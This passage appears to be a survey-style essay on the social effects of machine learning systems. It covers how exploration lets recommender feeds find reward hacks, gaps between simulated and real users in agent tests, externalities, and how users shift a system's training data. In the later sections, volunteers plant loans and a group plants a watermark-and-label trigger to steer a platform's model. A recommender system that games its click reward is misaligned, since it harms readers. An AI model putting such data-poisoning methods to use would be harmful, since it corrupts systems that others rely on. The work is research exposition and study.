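A system can exploit a flaw in its reward only if it encounters that flaw. Suppose a pool of 1,000 articles contains one with a misleading headline that most people click and then regret clicking. A greedy feed that has settled on another article may never show it. A feed with a million visits a day that picks an article at random on a third of them will show it about 330 times on the first day, record a high click rate, and promote it to everyone. The same exploration would also have allowed a good article to recover from a low early click rate.

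The taste for crime stories takes a month to develop, so showing single stories at random would probably not reveal it, but an A/B test lasting several months could. Amodei and colleagues warn that exploration which follows a consistent plan over a long period may do more harm than random actions. Krueger and colleagues' experiments with population-based training fit this concern, because the outer procedure selected learners that had changed their surroundings.

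Optimisation then takes the system into situations where nobody has checked the reward, as when the ten-unit feed went beyond one unit of provocation. Reward hacking has then caused a distributional shift. Some readers who dislike the new feed leave, so the next training set contains fewer signs that anything is wrong. An engineer who noticed only the change in the data might retrain the model, which would fit it more closely to the provoked readers who stayed.

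The remedies interact too. Less exploration means fewer trials on the public and fewer chances to find a reward hack, but it also makes a mistaken estimate about a group of borrowers more likely to last.

### Testing on simulated users

Simulation may reduce the risk of exploration, because a system can try bad actions on a simulated person without hurting anyone. Amodei and colleagues recommend learning about danger in simulation and then acting more cautiously in the real world. They add that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures every complex situation.

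People are especially hard to simulate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers on a test of customer-service agents. Normally, a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. In this study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. A developer who relied on the most favourable simulator would expect about 22 failures per 100 customers, but the actual number would be about 36.

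The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They tended to supply names, dates and order numbers at the start, whereas a real customer might say only that they need help with a return. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Real customers also showed anger more openly. Instructing one simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some habits more realistic but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6.

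The test's automatic reward was also unreliable. It checks whether the agent left the customer database in the expected final state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed it to be failures or only partly successful. An agent trained this way could therefore learn from both unrealistic customers and a poor proxy for success. The comparison is limited because the participants were paid to play customers and were not dealing with real flights. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real and simulated users for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, and took a first step towards closing it by combining simulators with complementary behaviours.

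The trade-off has a mathematical form. Suppose an operator builds a model of how people respond to predictions, fits it to $n$ observations, and uses it to choose a model $\hat\theta$ to deploy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the bound

$$\mathrm{PR}(\hat\theta) - \mathrm{PR}(\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}) \;\le\; \text{misspecification error} + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The left side is the extra loss compared with the best possible model. Misspecification error comes from wrong assumptions about people, and more data does not reduce it. A method that explores on real people avoids this error, but its statistical error shrinks only at a rate of about $n^{-1/(1+d)}$, where $d$ measures the dimension of the problem. The survey omits the minus sign in this rate.

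Suppose $d$ is 3, the misspecification error is 0.05, and all constants are 1. After 10,000 observations, the simulated approach has an error of 0.06 and live exploration has an error of 0.10. After a million, the errors are 0.051 and 0.032. They are equal at about 130,000 observations, so simulation is most useful early, when data are scarce. The formula includes only the operator's loss, so a careful operator might keep using simulation beyond that point to spare its users from live exploration.

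Some live exploration is unnecessary even without a simulator. An operator can calculate how a candidate model would have performed on today's users. If it knows how strongly people react to a change in the model, it can also calculate the most that the true result could differ from that estimate. Suppose the current model has a loss of 0.20, a candidate would have had a loss of 0.50 on the same users, and their reaction could change this by at most 0.10. The candidate's loss would be at least 0.40, which is still worse than the current model's, so the operator can reject it without deploying it.

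Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with user simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. This reduces the number of people exposed to poor agents. It helps less with slow effects, such as a change in taste, which a short task with a paid participant would not reveal.

### Accidents and incentives

Amodei and colleagues treat these harms as accidents but do not blame them on careless individuals. They think bad objectives have general causes and that researchers should look for general remedies.

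Overdorf and colleagues reply that this framing assumes the provider would fix the problem if it knew how, when it may have no incentive to do so. In their example, Uber could give all its drivers an equal chance of finding riders but still design the system as a whole to keep wages low, so that the low wages would be distributed fairly.

A provider that wants to fix a problem may also lack the means. Overdorf and colleagues point out that Waze has no explicit way to get feedback from residents who do not use the app. Niantic, which makes Pokémon Go, had difficulty correcting the shortage of in-game resources in rural areas. Raji and Dobbe describe a more expensive case, in which everyone involved wanted the system to work. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas invested \$62 million over five years in an adviser based on IBM's Watson. Because privacy law kept patient records out of reach,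 the system learned from published guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to be useful. A trial with only four lung cancer patients led to a new drug treatment for some lung cancers, but Watson could not learn from so few cases. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Amodei and colleagues write that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for the real goal of avoiding negative externalities, and they suggest modelling the interests of everyone a system affects. Overdorf and colleagues accept that better design methods are "absolutely necessary" and object only to relying on them alone. They also want regulation, taxes and democratic control to make providers bear the costs they cause.

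Technical remedies matter most where the provider's interests coincide with other people's. Cursor loses customers if its agent avoids work, and a lender forgoes profit if it rejects people who would have repaid, so a better method may be all they need. Where a remedy would cost the provider money, someone has to change the incentive first. Netflix cancelled a contest to improve its recommendations after a class action over the exposure of customers' viewing records. US law protected those records strictly, which made exposing them expensive, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have given way as readily if the protection had been weaker.

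A single incident can involve both kinds of failure, which is a reason to record them separately. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, distinguishes technical faults, such as invented facts and security holes, from problems such as misaligned incentives and weak governance. It classifies each harm by its mechanism so that a remedy can address the stage where the harm arose.

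### What society loses when a provider guesses wrong

Overdorf and colleagues express part of their argument in a formula. They begin with an ideal provider that wants to benefit society as well as itself. A setting $\theta$ of its system gives the provider a benefit $U(\theta)$ and society a benefit $B(\theta)$, but the provider has only an estimate of the social benefit, $\hat B(\theta)$. It considers the settings at which neither $U$ nor $\hat B$ could rise without the other falling, and chooses the one with the highest $\hat B$. Call this setting $\theta^*$, and let $\theta^\circ$ be the one it would have chosen if it had known $B$. The externality is

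$$\Delta B = B(\theta^*) - B(\theta^\circ),$$

and a negative value means that society has lost something. This provider is remarkably generous. Since it always takes the highest estimated social benefit, its own benefit only breaks ties.

Suppose a navigation app sends $\theta$ hundred cars a day through a town, and the true social benefit is $100 - (\theta - 10)^2$. The benefit is highest, at 100, with 1,000 cars. If the app's estimate leaves out some of the residents' costs, it might peak at 1,400 cars. Sending that many gives a benefit of 84, so $\Delta B$ is −16. If the estimate peaks at 1,800, the benefit is 36 and $\Delta B$ is −64. Doubling the error quadruples the loss, because a smooth curve is almost flat near its peak and gets steeper further away.

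Overdorf and colleagues show that something similar holds approximately whenever the benefit functions are smooth and strictly concave, meaning that they curve downwards like an upturned bowl. They ask how fast the social benefit rises if the provider moves a little weight from its estimate to the true function. The rate is about

$$-\nabla B(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla B(\theta^*),$$

where $\nabla B$ is the slope of the true benefit at the chosen setting and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the provider's combined objective. In the example, the rate is $8^2/2 = 32$ for the smaller error and $16^2/2 = 128$ for the larger one. Even a partial correction is worth having. Moving a tenth of the weight to the true function removes 19% of the loss. Real harms may not follow such a smooth curve, though, since a street can go from free-flowing to blocked with a few more cars.

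A better estimate helps only if the provider acts on it. If the app maximised its own benefit, which peaked at 2,000 cars, the social benefit would be zero however accurate its estimate was. Overdorf and colleagues expect externalities to be larger in such cases than when a provider merely lacks information.

The formula also leaves out power. $B$ is often defined as the sum of individual benefits. If 1,000 drivers each save two minutes and 50 residents each lose 30, the sum is positive by 500 minutes, and the app's route counts as an improvement. The sum does not reflect whether the residents had any say, or whether the drivers are richer and better able to complain. Someone also has to decide whose benefit to count and how to weigh it, and people with influence can shape that decision, so the "true" $B$ may already favour them. Overdorf and colleagues admit that they struggled to express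 their own proposals in such terms.

Performative power, the later measure of how far a firm can move people's behaviour, fills part of this gap. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate it with Google's influence over price-comparison sites. In an experiment with a browser extension, consistently moving the top search result down reduced its traffic by as much as 66%. They assume that 80% of a site's search visitors come from Google, that 70% of those come when the site is in the top two results, and that the average effect is a fifth smaller than the maximum. Google could then divert

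$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.66 \approx 30\%$$

of the site's visitors. The result is only as good as the assumptions, but a regulator could replace them with measurements. It shows how much a firm can change, not whether it should be the one to decide.

### Changing a system from outside

If a provider will not or cannot act, the people affected can sometimes change the system's inputs. Overdorf and colleagues call tools for this "protective optimisation technologies". People had already improvised some. Residents reported false road closures to Waze to keep traffic off their streets. Uber drivers switched off their apps at the same time so that the system would detect a shortage and raise fares, then switched them on again. A browser extension called AdNauseam clicks on advertisements in the background so that advertisers' profiles of its users become useless.

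Overdorf and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. If $x$ is the system's normal input and $x'$ is a changed version, the designer of the tool looks for changes that achieve

$$\min_{x'} \left\{ C(x \to x'),\; -B_{\text{pot}}(\theta^*) \right\}, \qquad \theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\, U(x'; \theta).$$

$C$ is the cost of the changes and $B_{\text{pot}}$ is the benefit to the people the tool protects. The condition on the right means the system will keep maximising its own objective, but on the new inputs. The tool has to make the system profit most from the outcome that the tool's designers want.

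Their first case is Leonia, a small New Jersey town beside a bridge into New York. Waze sent so many drivers through it that the town briefly closed its streets to non-local traffic, which turned out to be illegal. Overdorf and colleagues looked for the cheapest set of streets to slow down, with speed bumps or lower limits for example, so that every route through town would take longer than the highway. They assumed that Waze always picks the fastest route, and they used each street's length as the cost of changing it. The table gives the highway speed below which Waze would start sending drivers through the town.

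| Town | No changes | Selected streets up to 25% slower | Selected streets up to 75% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonia, New Jersey | 31 mph | 26 mph | 19 mph |
| Lieusaint, France | 16 mph | not reported | 10 mph |

The changes would therefore keep drivers away in moderate congestion but not in a severe jam, when the route through town would be faster than the highway whatever the town did to its streets. Residents' own journeys would also take longer, more so in Lieusaint than in smaller Leonia. The diverted cars would probably go through some other town. These results come from calculations on street maps, and no town tested them on its roads. The method also requires authority over the streets, which a group of residents does not have.

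In the second case, a lender wrongly rejects people with little money in their bank accounts. Volunteers take out loans and repay them so that the training data for the lender's next model includes evidence that similar applicants repay. To choose the loans, the researchers add each possible application to the training data in turn, retrain the model, and measure how much the errors for the target group fall. From the applications the current model would approve, they select those that reduce these errors most.

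This was tested on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applications, with a simple scoring model trained on 800 of them. Ten extra loans, or 1.25% of the training data, reduced wrongful rejections in the target group by nine. When other people also took out loans in the meantime, the reduction was seven. Wrongful rejections of everyone else did not change on average.

The model also approved more people who would not repay, and their number rose sharply from the seventh loan onwards. Overdorf and colleagues say the harm passes to the bank, but borrowers who default are harmed too. They acknowledge a wider worry that cheap access to credit can draw poorer people into debts that leave them worse off in the long run. The method also needs volunteers with suitable backgrounds and the money to repay. The researchers had the bank's training data, which a real group would have to approximate.

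From the bank's point of view, the volunteers have deliberately caused a distributional shift. Their loans are real and their repayments honest, but the model cannot distinguish them from typical applicants. The same technique would work for people with worse motives. Overdorf and colleagues warn that if several groups try to influence one system, those with the most knowledge and money will probably win, although the weakest may need protection most.

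### Collective action by users

Later researchers have studied how many people such a strategy needs. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) describes the general set-up, in which some of a platform's users agree on a rule for editing their own data and the platform trains on a mix of edited and unedited data.

A theorem that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present covers a group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of users. Its members add an inconspicuous signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark in a video, and attach the label they want the platform to associate with it. If a fraction $\xi$ of ordinary data already carries the signal by chance, the platform's model assigns the desired label to marked items with a probability of at least

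$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi .$$

Suppose 10,000 of a million video makers take part, and the watermark occurs by chance in one ordinary video in 1,000. If each person contributes one video, the training data contain 10,000 marked videos from the group and 990 from others, so the label is right for most marked videos. The formula guarantees success at least 90% of the time. With only 1,000 participants, it guarantees almost nothing, but if they choose a watermark that occurs by chance in one video in 100,000, it guarantees success at least 99% of the time.

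If the platform promotes videos that receive the desired label, and promotion adds \$50 to a video's income, the larger group gains at least \$45 per video on average. This gain grows with the platform's influence over what people watch. The basic theorem assumes that the platform fits its data perfectly and that the watermark does not affect a video's ordinary income. The theorem does not cover a platform that detects and removes the watermark.

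In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied listeners who promote a new song on a music recommender by placing it at carefully chosen points in their own playlists. As few as 60 playlists could get the song recommended up to 25 times as often as its share of the training data would suggest, while other recommendations stayed largely the same. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) adds that the strategy takes very little technical skill, though it leaves building an app to coordinate the participants for future work. Listeners can only play one song at a time, so more plays for one artist still mean fewer for others, even if the loss to each is tiny.

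Groups with different aims can interfere with each other. If two equally large groups used the same watermark for opposite labels, they could not both succeed. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derive limits on success that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' size and plans. These limits would help a group decide whether to go ahead, but not how to reach agreement with the others.

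*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes the research on collective action as primarily theoretical, and the Uber drivers' improvised fare rises are closer to practice than most of it. This kind of collective action also gives influence only to people whose data the system trains on, which excludes a resident of Leonia who has never installed Waze.
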